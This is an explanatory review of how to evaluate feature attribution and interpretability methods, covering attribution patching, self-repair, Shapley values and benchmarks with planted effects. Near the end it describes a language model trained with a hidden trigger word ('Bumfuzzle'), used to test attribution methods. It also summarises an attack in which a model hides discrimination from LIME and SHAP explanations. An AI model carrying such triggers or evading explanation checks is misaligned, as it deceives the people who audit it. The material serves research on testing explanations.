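Dhamdhere and colleagues then compared conductance with the effects of ablating filters in an image classifier, using 100 images and the ten filters with the highest conductance for each image. The correlation with the ablation effects was 0.92 for the gradient times the activation, 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for internal influence and 0.07 for the activation alone. They consider the top result an artefact, because ablating one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient. But the resemblance is an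 advantage for someone who wants to know the effect of ablating one filter.

Conductance was more useful than influence for finding groups of filters. Ablating the filters with the highest conductance changed the prediction after an average of 3.7 filters, out of 5,484. Ablating the ten filters with the highest influence changed it for only five of the 100 images. The paper doesn't report this test for the gradient times the activation.

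*Attribution patching* estimates the result of activation patching. If M is the output score, a is the component's activation and δ is the change that the patch would make, the estimate is

estimated effect = ∇ₐM · δ

This takes two forward runs, to find the activations on both inputs, and one backward pass, which gives the gradients for all components.

The estimate can be very wrong if the output is saturated, as in the earlier example of the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) at x = 6. Suppose x is now a neuron's activation, and the patch changes it from 6 to 0. The table compares the actual change in the probability with several estimates:

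| Method | Change in probability |
|---|---|
| Actual patch | −0.498 |
| Attribution patching | −0.015 |
| Average of five gradients along the path | −0.498 |
| One second-order step | −0.059 |
| Five second-order steps | −0.488 |

Attribution patching misses almost the whole effect because the gradient at 6 is almost zero. It overestimates the effect in the opposite direction. The gradient at 0 is 0.25, so the estimated effect of patching in a 6 is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, which would raise the probability from 0.5 to 2.

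The third row averages the gradients along the path from 6 to 0, as IG does, using the midpoints of five equal segments. With enough points, this average gives the exact effect. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for neurons in language models, moving one neuron's activation from its value on one input to its value on another while the rest of the network processes the original input. Conductance instead moves the whole input, so all the neurons change together, and divides the total effect among them.

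The path average requires a separate series of gradients for each neuron, so Arora and colleagues also use a faster method called RelP, which treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed multipliers and needs only one backward pass. With RelP, they found about 200 neurons in a model with 8 billion weights that were almost enough to make verbs agree with their subjects. In this test, all the other neurons in the feedforward layers were set to their average values.

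### Second-order corrections

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the sources of error in attribution patching. They found that the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the neuron's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors of over 750 per cent.

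They add the second-order term for the whole network instead:

corrected effect = ∇ₐM · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is again the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, but a program can compute Hδ without building the whole table. For large changes, the method divides the patch into several steps and corrects each one. In theory, the remaining error shrinks with the square of the number of steps.

They tested this on language models with up to 9 billion weights. In one task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Another task asks for facts. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

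| Model and task | Attribution patching | One corrected step | Five corrected steps | IG with ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

The correction works very well in some cases, but its errors on factual questions remain large. One step also made the estimates for Pythia much worse because the patch was too large for a second-order approximation. IG's error on that task was still about 18 per cent with 35 steps, although the exact integral would have no error, so step size is probably not the only problem.

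Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, which is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the original estimate. On Pythia, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were wrong by that much. They recommend computing the score for every component and correcting only the flagged estimates. But the correction uses the same second-order term as the score, so anyone who has computed the score can already correct the estimate.

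By Zhang and Wang's count, correcting the estimate for one attention head takes two backward passes for each prompt, whereas patching the head takes one forward run and gives the exact effect. Attribution patching is valuable because it estimates the effects of all components at once, but it seems better to patch the few that look important or doubtful.

### Self-repair

Even an exact ablation effect can understate a layer's contribution, because later layers may compensate for the loss. McGrath and colleagues ablated layers in a language model on 1,209 factual prompts and often found that this did less damage than removing only the layer's direct contribution. They had expected at least as much damage, since later layers would also lose information they needed. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the correct answer. Late feedforward layers,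 which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together made up for about 70 per cent of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues call this self-repair the Hydra effect.

This model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. An earlier hypothesis was that models learn self-repair from dropout. McGrath and colleagues suggest that ordinary training may sometimes break components and so reward backups, but they stress that this is a conjecture.

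In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect for individual attention heads on ordinary text, across models of different sizes and families. The repair was usually incomplete.

The most closely studied case of a network compensating for ablated parts is GPT-2 Small on the task with Mary and John. Three heads, called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three lowers the correct name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads roughly triple their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held the backup heads at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that these heads help preserve the answer.

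Part of the repair comes from heads that normally lower the correct name's score. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied two such heads, which suppress the name the model is about to predict. When the name movers are ablated, these heads have less to suppress, which accounts for 39 per cent of the self-repair. Other heads had no large negative effect before the ablation but began to raise the correct name's score after it.

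Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that self-repair is not a reaction to damage at all. In four models that judged whether statements were true, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then changed the dose to these neurons and measured how much each later unit contributed to the answer. For most units, the contribution followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

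A unit with a negative γ is a *counterweight*. Its contribution to the right answer rises steadily as the main signal weakens, and its γ is the same with or without an intervention. Of 81 later units, 52 were counterweights and 16 had a positive γ. The lines also predicted the results at doses not used to fit them.

This explains why some repair appears without a special backup mechanism. But the researchers selected units linked to words for truth and falsehood and tested only one task, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test were counterweights, and the other three did not fit the pattern. It's therefore too early to conclude that all self-repair works this way.

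### Why a small effect doesn't mean a component is unused

Self-repair can make ablating a component change the output by less than the component contributes. For example, suppose component A outputs 3, component B outputs max(0, 2 − A), and the network adds the two. B normally outputs 0, so the network outputs 3. Ablating A by setting it to 0 lowers the network's output by only 1, because B rises to 2. Ablating B changes nothing, and the gradient of B's output with respect to A is also zero, so these two measurements can't distinguish B from a component that always outputs 0.

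Gong and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Scores based on a component's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact network can be identical for a dormant backup and an irrelevant component. Their method tells the two apart by ablating each candidate in the intact network and again after removing the main components, then measuring how much the effect of ablating it grows. In the example, B's effect grows from 0 to 2.

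On GPT-2 Small, the method ranked a known backup head above another head chosen at random 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact network. Removing three other heads that were about as important as the name movers reduced the figure to 40 per cent, so the result depends on removing the right components. The method was much less accurate elsewhere. In 12 tests covering four mechanisms, its average rank correlation with the measured repair was 0.12.

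An ablation can have a small effect for reasons other than self-repair. The component can raise the output along one path and lower it along another, or the replacement value can be close to the original. A small effect shows only that the output barely changes when this component is set to this value and the other components are free to respond. Measuring the direct effect or ablating several components together can reveal a contribution that a single ablation misses.

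### Shapley values for neurons

One can also try to account for every combination of components. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) extends Shapley values from input features to components. The method starts from a fully ablated network and measures how much restoring each component improves the network's performance.

In the example with A and B, restoring A first adds 3, and then restoring B adds nothing. Restoring B first adds 2, and then restoring A adds 1. Averaging each component's contribution over the two orders gives Shapley values of 2 for A and 1 for B. B's nonzero value reveals its role as a backup, but it also gives B a third of the credit for an output to which it contributed nothing in the original run.

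A network with 100 components has about 10³⁰ possible combinations, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values from random samples. They use a bandit algorithm, which quickly stops sampling components that are clearly unimportant and concentrates on those that might rank near the top. Removing just the 30 filters with the highest values from Inception-v3, a large image classifier, destroyed its accuracy. They also used the method to find filters responsible for biased predictions in face recognition, and suggest removing such filters as a quick way to repair a model.

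The result for Inception-v3 shows that the method finds a group of filters the network can't do without. It doesn't confirm each filter's individual value, which is an average over many networks with large parts missing. Someone who wants to know what happens when a particular set of filters fails can ablate that set directly.

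## Why a network's true feature effects are not simply there to be looked up

Anyone who can run a network can measure exactly how its output changes when one input goes from one value to another. But "the effect of feature x₁" leaves open which two values of x₁ to compare and which values the other features should have.

The logical function OR shows the problem with only two features. OR(x₁, x₂) is 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can compute it with one ReLU neuron, as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). Suppose a hospital uses such a network to recommend a follow-up appointment when either of two tests is positive. Four rows describe everything it does:

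| Test 1 | Test 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a patient with two positive tests, measured against a baseline of two negative ones, the effect of test 1 has at least four values:

- Removing test 1, by changing it from 1 to 0 while test 2 stays at 1, changes the output by 0.
- Adding test 1 to the baseline, where test 2 is 0, changes the output by 1.
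- The Shapley value averages these two results over the two possible orders, which gives 0.5.
- The average effect is 1 − p, where p is the proportion of patients whose second test is positive. Setting test 1 to 1 gives an output of 1 for everyone, and setting it to 0 gives an average output of p.

All four values are correct. No further experiment could show that one of them is the true effect, because the table already contains every fact about the function.

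Philosophers call such cases *overdetermination*. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither rock caused the bottle to shatter. Under the version of Halpern and Pearl's definition that Strobel and colleagues use, the two rocks together are the cause, but the definition doesn't assign each rock a share of the effect.

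The logical function AND, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1, reverses the first two results. Removing either input changes the output from 1 to 0, while adding one input to the baseline leaves the output at 0. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses this contrast to explain why neither kind of experiment finds every component that matters.

Mueller wrote in 2024 that several causes of one effect usually add up in large language models, and that nobody had yet demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination in one. Chen, Yang and colleagues then looked for it in GPT-2 Small in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025). They compared the connections that mattered when removed from a normal run with those that mattered when restored to a corrupted run. If a connection mattered only when restored, they classified it as part of an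 OR gate.

Removing one of these connections had little effect, but this was almost guaranteed because the researchers had selected connections for that property. Removing whole sets of connections gives better evidence. On three language tasks, removing a set found with both kinds of experiment did more damage than removing an equally large set found by removal alone. In the task with Mary and John, almost all the connections into an OR gate came from components with the same function, as one would expect of duplicates.

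### The choices behind an effect

In an additive function such as 3x₁ + 2x₂, changing x₁ from 0 to 1 always adds 3, whatever x₂ is. Removal, addition, the Shapley value and the average effect all give 3, so there is a single effect to look up. Features in a neural network usually interact, so the measured effect depends on several choices about how to measure it.

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show that 26 attribution methods differ only in how they remove features, which model behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the results. These choices are largely independent, and the researchers recombined them to produce more than 60 new methods.

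The summary determines how features share a joint effect. The *Banzhaf value*, an alternative to the Shapley value, gives equal weight to every subset of the other features instead of every order. Suppose the hospital has three tests, all positive, and one positive test is enough for a follow-up. Test 1 changes the output only when neither of the others is present. This happens in one of the four subsets of the other tests, so its Banzhaf value is 1/4. Test 1 comes first in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3.

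The scores also depend on what counts as one feature. If the laboratory reports tests 2 and 3 as a single combined result, the Shapley value of test 1 rises from 1/3 to 1/2, although the recommendations stay the same. Researchers make the same kind of choice whenever they group an image's pixels into regions.

With n features, each either present or absent, there are 2ⁿ subsets to test, which is about a million for 20 features and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. Researchers therefore rely on samples or shortcuts for large networks. Testing only single features or pairs can miss an effect. If ten features are present and any one of them is enough to produce the output, removing any nine changes nothing. More computing power would not remove the ambiguity, because it remains even for OR, which has only four subsets and a known output for each.

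Researchers must also choose a *replacement value* for the feature they remove. Covert and colleagues list 14 ways of removing a feature, and some measure different things. Blurring an image removes fine detail but leaves large objects such as mountains recognisable. Training a new network without the feature measures how well a network can predict without it, not how the original network used it.

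Covert and colleagues argue that averaging over the missing features, given the values of the known ones, is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Shapley values calculated this way, called conditional Shapley values, can credit a feature that the model ignores. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* describes a linear model trained on a health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The conditional Shapley values also credited body mass index, which was not an input, because it is correlated with the inputs.

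An average effect depends on the *population* it is averaged over. If 5 per cent of patients at a screening clinic have a positive second test, the average effect of test 1 there is 0.95. On a specialist ward where 80 per cent do, the average effect in the same network is 0.2.

Researchers must also choose which behaviour to measure, such as the network's output or its error, which CXPlain uses. If a patient with two positive tests is healthy and needs no follow-up, adding test 1 to the baseline raises both the output and the error by 1.

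Finally, the altered input may be *off-distribution*, meaning unlike anything in the training data. Suppose the two tests always agreed during training. A network that computes OR, one that computes AND and one that copies test 1 would all fit the data perfectly. If we remove test 1 from a patient with two positive tests, the OR network's output stays at 1, while the other two outputs fall to 0. Each result is exact, but it depends on how the network responds to a combination that was absent from its training data.

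In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) point out that models trained on the same data, with similar accuracy, can disagree about such inputs. They accept that testing a network on these inputs helps with debugging, but argue that most users want to know how it behaves on inputs it is qualified to handle. Sarpong and Commey go further and call the predictions on such inputs "undefined in a deeper sense". That seems too strong, because the network gives a definite output for any input, though it is doubtful whether we can learn anything about real cases from that output.

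An explanation of a model's predictions may tell us very little if someone has designed the model to mislead. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and SHAP, which both run the model on artificial inputs. A model can discriminate on real data but behave harmlessly on the artificial inputs, so the explanations show no discrimination.

### Two meanings of ground truth

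Researchers use "ground truth" to mean either the features that determine the correct label in the world or the features that influence the network's prediction (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026, *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*). If a network recognises cows by the grass around them, the cow is the ground truth in the first sense and the grass in the second. A saliency map that highlights the grass is therefore correct only in the second sense.

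*True to the Model or True to the Data?* contains an experiment for each meaning. In the first, the researchers used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They then trained a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. Conditional Shapley values, which spread credit over correlated genes, identified more of the 40 than unconditional ones did. This helps in choosing genes to study in the laboratory, but it doesn't make the conditional values a better description of the model.

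In the second experiment, a model predicted whether loan applicants would default. The researchers set each applicant's features to their averages, starting with the feature with the highest Shapley value. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked the features by unconditional Shapley values. This test measures the model's own behaviour, but the result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's unconditional Shapley value is exactly how much the prediction falls when that feature is set to its average.

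Confusing the two meanings can make a good attribution method look bad. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compares attribution methods with the formulas that generated the labels in artificial data. It leaves out the examples the network misclassified, about 8 to 16 per cent of the total, because the network may have used other features to reach a wrong answer. The precaution is sensible, but a network can also use other features to reach a right answer. If two features always agree, for example, the network can rely on either one.

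Regions marked by people have the same limitation. In a common test, annotators draw a box around the object in each photograph, and researchers measure how much of the attribution falls inside it. At best, the box identifies what makes the label correct. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, Integrated Gradients (IG) highlighted part of the leaf under a cabbage butterfly as well as the butterfly itself. The box test counts this as an error, even if the leaf helped the network recognise the butterfly.

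A method can also pass the box test without describing the network. A program that located the butterfly and coloured it in would get a perfect score without running the network. Sarpong and Commey describe this as confusing *plausibility* (agreement with human judgement) with *faithfulness* (agreement with the model's behaviour). Katakam likewise calls it circular to judge methods by whether experts find them plausible or whether the methods agree with one another.

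Freiesleben and König distinguish between a justification, which gives good reasons for a decision, and an explanation, which gives the actual reasons. If researchers adjust an attribution method until its maps look right to people, the maps may justify decisions that the network made for other reasons.

### When a saliency map looks wrong

IG may have highlighted the leaf because the network really uses leaves, since butterflies often sit on them, or because IG's baseline or path inflated the leaf's attribution. If we black out the leaf to check and the score falls, the network may just be reacting to a strange black patch. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because of this difficulty.

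Chattopadhyay and colleagues call it the non-identifiability of the "source of error" and consider it impossible to tell a bad method from a badly trained network. This is true if we have only the map and our own idea of what it should look like. With access to the network, we can learn more by running it on realistic images in which the butterfly and the leaf are each present or absent. The scores for "butterfly" might be:

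| Image | Score |
|---|---|
| Butterfly on a leaf | 0.90 |
| Butterfly on a stone | 0.88 |
| Leaf alone | 0.50 |
| Stone alone | 0.02 |

These invented scores would show that the network responds to leaves, since adding a leaf raises the score by 0.48 when there is no butterfly. But when the butterfly is there, replacing the leaf with a stone lowers the score by only 0.02. A map could therefore reasonably highlight the leaf or ignore it. The four runs show how the network responds to the leaf, but they don't determine what share of the 0.90 the leaf should get.

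### Fixing the question

Freiesleben and König argue that a purpose can restore a notion of ground truth, because one can then test how well an explanation serves that purpose. In the hospital example, each of the four values for test 1 is the right answer to a particular question:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Would this patient still get a follow-up if test 1 had been negative? | Yes, so the effect is 0 |
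| Would a positive test 1 be enough without a positive test 2? | Yes, so the effect is 1 |
| How many more follow-ups per patient would there be if test 1 were positive for everyone instead of negative for everyone? | 1 − p |
| How should two laboratories split one fee for this referral if they agree to average over both orders? | 0.5 each |

The first three answers describe what would happen under a stated change. The fourth depends on a rule the laboratories agreed on, and they could have agreed on a different one.

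Freiesleben and König also deny that one explanation technique can serve every purpose, and their denial follows from the same argument. If a bank refuses someone a loan, for instance, advice on how to get one next time should leave out age, because nobody can become younger. But someone who wants to contest the decision may need to know that age affected it.

They go too far, however, when they call it a misconception that explanation methods can be wrong. Their reason is that the methods "describe the formal aspects they describe", but a method can fail to compute the quantity it is meant to estimate. Attribution patching missed almost the whole effect in the saturated example from the previous section. A user can also draw a false conclusion from a correct score, for example by taking a removal effect of zero to mean that the network ignores the feature.

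When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both explain the same output and divide the input into the same features. They then suggest comparing the methods' baselines and how they treat absent features, and measuring each method's approximation error. A disagreement counts as substantive only if it remains after these checks. By this standard, the removal effect of 0 and the Shapley value of 0.5 for test 1 don't conflict, because they measure different things.

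## Tests with effects planted in the data or the network

Researchers can build a feature's effect into the data or the network, then check whether an attribution method finds it. This works only if the network has the planted effect. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared the average causal effect (ACE) with Integrated Gradients (IG) on artificial sequences in which three inputs indicated the class, but the trained network hardly used the third.

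### Forcing a network to use a planted feature

Suppose a general hospital and a cancer centre contribute X-rays to a data set, and only the cancer centre prints a timestamp on its images. A network trained to detect cancer could use the timestamp, the tumours or both. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that adding a timestamp therefore doesn't determine which of these a correct saliency map should highlight.

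Some earlier benchmarks assumed that a network would use a planted feature if it predicted the class. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, combined objects with background scenes and expected an object to get a high score if it always appeared with the same class of scene. Zhou and colleagues object that a network could classify the scene without using the object. They also trained a network on a similar data set of dogs and birds, and found that it was accurate on images with only the animal, only the background or both.

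They solved this by making every feature except the planted one useless for predicting the label. They collected photographs of bird species that networks easily confuse, and gave each photograph one of two labels at random. They then altered only the photographs with the positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring the edges or dimming the centre. The bird itself carries no information about the label, so a network that ignores the alteration will be right about half the time. The chance that it gets at least 95 per cent of 200 test images right is less than one in 10⁴³. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 exceeded 95 per cent, so those 70 must have used the alteration.

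The correct attribution covers the whole region where an alteration could appear, even in photographs without one, because a network can recognise the negative class by the absence of a watermark. The score is the share of total absolute attribution that falls inside this region, and it should be close to 100 per cent.

None of the five methods tested came consistently close. The best was SHAP, in a gradient-based version similar to Expected Gradients. It put 69 per cent of its attribution inside regions that covered 40 per cent of the image on average, so a random map would have put 40 per cent there. The other four were plain gradients, LIME, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and Grad-CAM (which uses the activations of a late layer). The test didn't include IG. The methods often detected a watermark better than its absence. SHAP detected faint watermarks,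 which people are most likely to miss, less well than obvious ones.

Because the labels are random, the planted region must determine the network's decisions, but the rest of the image may still affect its scores. A network could give the correct label a slightly higher score for one species than for another and still choose the correct label every time. A map that highlights part of the bird would then be correct. One could test whether the bird affects the score by swapping in a different bird, leaving the watermark in place and measuring how much the score changes.

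The answer is also less definite when the original labels keep some of their meaning. If Zhou and colleagues preserve 80 per cent of the labels, a perfect network can use both the bird and the watermark. They calculate that the watermark's Shapley share could be anything from 0.7 to 1.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses a simpler design, placing circles, squares and triangles on pages from *Where's Waldo?*. It treats the shape as the correct answer, assuming that the network bases its decision on it. The assumption is reasonable if the background contains no clue to the label, but a network might need only one corner to recognise a triangle.

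### Labels computed from a formula

Katakam generates artificial tables with 20 features, of which only the first five or six affect the label. In the interaction task, the three classes have the scores x₀x₁ + x₂, x₃x₄ + x₅ and x₀x₃ + x₁x₄. The label is the class with the highest score after random noise is added.

Katakam computes the correct attribution by multiplying the gradient of the true class score by each feature's distance from its average. For example, if all the averages are 0 and the first class has x₀ = 2, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.5, the three features get 2, 2 and 1.5. IG and Shapley values, applied to the same formula with the averages as the baseline, would give 1, 1 and 1.5, ranking x₂ first instead of last. These methods would therefore not get a perfect score even on a network that had learned the formula perfectly.

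The table shows the average rank correlation with the reference. Input × gradient is the gradient multiplied by the feature's value, and AGOP-IxG is Katakam's own method:

| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| IG | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Input × gradient | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

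AGOP-IxG is a version of input × gradient that keeps only the directions in which the network's gradients are large across the training data. On the interaction task, it gave 40 per cent of its attribution to features that play no part in the formula, compared with 54 per cent for input × gradient. Katakam counts this as an improvement, but the network had fitted every training label, including those that the noise had changed, so it may have responded to some of the irrelevant features. Filtering out such responses makes the attribution map more similar to the formula but may make it less accurate about the network.

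Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the reference from the trained model's own output. They start from FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images in which combinations of parts such as beaks, wings and tails determine the class. The correct attribution for a part is the change in the model's output when they remove that part. The training data include birds with missing parts, so the altered images stay within the training distribution. The reference is valid even if the model is often wrong, because it describes what the model does.

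For tabular data, they trained a network on three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The correct attribution for a feature is the change in the output when its value falls by one step. They scored each method by how much its attributions overlap with the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Plain gradients scored 0.98, IG 0.64, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values from samples) 0.60 and LIME 0.56.

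Plain gradients were almost certain to score best, because the change in the output after a step of 0.01 is nearly the gradient times 0.01. The next lower value is itself a baseline, although Miró-Nicolau and colleagues say that their design avoids needing an external one. Suppose the output is 0.5a + 0.25b, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.8. Lowering a by one step reduces the output by 0.005, and lowering b by one step reduces it by 0.0025, so the reference assigns two thirds of the credit to a. IG with a baseline of zero assigns 0.1 to a and 0.2 to b, so a gets one third. The overlap is 0.67, although both answers are exact for their baselines.

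On the bird silhouettes, the ranking of the methods depended on the measure of agreement. IG, plain gradients and DeepLIFT tied at 0.38 on overlap, and LIME was last at 0.29. On a measure of how well a map separates relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones, LIME came first with 0.93, while plain gradients scored 0.50, the same as a random map. LIME had an advantage here because it scored whole image segments, which already separated the bird from the background.

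A third test used the birds' outlines converted into time series. RISE had the highest overlap at 0.52, compared with 0.44 for LIME and 0.007 for KernelSHAP. RISE hides random parts of the input and averages the resulting scores. The test didn't include IG or plain gradients.

### Networks with weights set by hand

Researchers can never be sure that a trained network learned exactly what they planted. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) therefore set the weights of small networks by hand, so that each network performs one known computation. They compare these tests to software unit tests, which check one function at a time.

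In the interaction test, a switch determines the weight of another feature, x. Suppose the weight is 1 when the switch is off and 3 when it is on. If x is 2 and the switch is on, the output is 6. To compute the correct attribution, Lee and colleagues first set x to 0, which lowers the output by 6, and then turn the switch off, which changes nothing. They therefore attribute 6 to x and 0 to the switch.

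In the conflict test, a second feature cancels the effect of x. If x alone would produce an output of 6, the output with both features is 0. This time, Lee and colleagues remove the cancelling feature first, which raises the output to 6, and then x, which lowers it back to 0. The reference effects are therefore +6 for x and −6 for the cancelling feature.

They scored the methods on 1,000 test examples for each task, and repeated the tests with networks trained on the same data. The table shows the mean squared error:

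| Method | Interaction, hand-built | Interaction, trained | Conflict, hand-built | Conflict, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Input × gradient | 0.000 | 0.124 | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.128 | 0.131 | 0.470 | 0.574 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.099 | 0.104 | 0.179 | 0.253 |

IG's perfect score on the hand-built interaction network depends on the order in which Lee and colleagues removed the features. If they had turned the switch off first, the output would have fallen from 6 to 2, and the correct answer would have been 4 for the switch and 2 for x. The Shapley value averages the two orders and assigns 4 to x and 2 to the switch, so it is partly wrong under either order.

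The correct answer in the conflict test also depends on which feature is removed first. The cancelling feature reduces the gradients in the hand-built network to zero, so IG gives both features a score of 0. If Lee and colleagues had removed x first, as they did in the interaction test, the output would have stayed at 0 throughout. The correct answer would then have been 0 for both features, matching IG's scores.

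The results on hand-built networks also don't carry over to trained ones. IG beat Shapley sampling on the hand-built interaction network but was slightly worse on the trained ones, and the opposite happened on the conflict task. Lee and colleagues suggest that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer of its gradients are zero.

A test that doesn't depend on a baseline or an order gave a more useful result. Some features in this test add the same amount to every class's score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so their correct attribution is zero. On the hand-built network, every method passed except DeepLIFT, which had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this error to a normalisation step that Captum, a popular software library, applied in the wrong place. Moving the step to the right place reduced the error to zero.

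Lee and colleagues also planted an effect in a language model with about a billion weights. They trained it to reply with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle", and measured how much of each method's attribution went to that word. They made two versions, both of which responded to the word every time:

| Method | Milder training | Stronger training |
|---|---|---|
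| Removing one word at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| IG | −0.006 | 0.040 |

Lee and colleagues attribute IG's poor result to its path, which passes through blends of two words that don't correspond to any real text. In the milder version, even removing the trigger, which measures its effect directly, gave it a score of only 0.078. Other words therefore also affected the output, so the trigger wasn't the whole correct answer, which may also explain the low scores in that version. The trigger came closer to being the whole correct answer in the stronger version, but the training had also damaged the model, reducing its accuracy on school mathematics problems from about 50 per cent to 8 per cent.

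The designers of these tests acknowledge that the networks are artificial. *AttributionLab* (2023) compares its synthetic settings to a laboratory, which may look primitive but lets researchers examine a method thoroughly before anyone relies on it. Lee and colleagues argue that only a synthetic model is guaranteed to do what the researchers intended, and that features that cancel out or interact also occur in medicine and finance. They don't claim to rank the methods definitively.

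The methods do not rank consistently across these benchmarks. IG tied for first on the hand-built interactions, came third of five on Katakam's and came last on the trigger word. Plain gradients did best on Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' tabular test but, by one measure, did no better than chance on their images. Shapley methods cannot be ranked as a group either. KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling estimate the same kind of value, but KernelSHAP's error on the hand-built conflict network was more than eight times as large. Tests with planted effects give stronger evidence against a method that misses the effect completely than in favor of one that wins by a small margin.

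### Planted causal effects

*Causal Integrated Gradients* tests attributions against effects defined with the do-operator. The researchers generated features from a known structural causal model, made the outcome a weighted sum of some of them, and trained a linear model to predict it. A feature's reference effect is the change in the expected prediction when they change the feature from its baseline to its actual value and let the features it influences respond. They hold fixed the other features that have no causes in the causal graph.

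The paper's own method matched this reference best. It was about as accurate as causal Shapley values and took minutes instead of hours. According to the paper, nobody had previously compared attribution methods directly with this kind of effect.

The reference favours methods that count indirect effects. In the earlier example, where a network predicts income from education and job level, the reference would be 18 for education and 10 for job level. IG gives them 8 and 10, so it ranks them in the wrong order by this standard, although it correctly describes the network's response to each input. The new method and causal Shapley values also received the true equations that link the features, so the experiment shows how they perform with perfect causal knowledge but not with a mistaken graph.

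None of these benchmarks includes the ACE. Reddy and colleagues included it in a comparison on artificial data, but they checked the estimates against the total effects in the data rather than the effects in the network.

### Planted circuits

Researchers can also plant a *circuit* in a network, meaning a set of components and connections that together perform a task. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) presents 86 small transformers with known circuits. Most of the circuits come from Tracr, a tool that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. One such program calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x.

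Tracr's own networks are unrealistic because most of their weights are zero. Gupta and colleagues therefore train a new transformer to copy each circuit, with three requirements:

- The network must give the correct output.
- If they replace the activation of a circuit component with its activation on another input, the output must change as it would in the original program.
- If they do the same to a component outside the circuit, the output must not change.

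Without the third requirement, components outside the circuit also affected the output.

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods for finding circuits on 16 of these networks, and measured how well each method ranked the true connections above the others. ACDC, which intervenes on connections one after another and cuts those that make little difference, did best overall. It scored higher than attribution patching about 91 per cent of the time. Against a version of attribution patching that averages gradients as IG does, it scored higher only 55 per cent of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. The other two methods learn what to keep, one by selecting components and the other by selecting connections. ACDC clearly beat the first, but had only a slight advantage over the second.

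Plain attribution patching may have done badly because of how Gupta and colleagues trained the networks. They trained until the networks met all three requirements perfectly, and found that the gradients were then very small. They call the benchmark a worst-case analysis, arguing that if a method fails on such simple networks, it won't give faithful results on large language models. But if the small gradients come from the unusual training, a method could fail on these networks and still work on an ordinary one.

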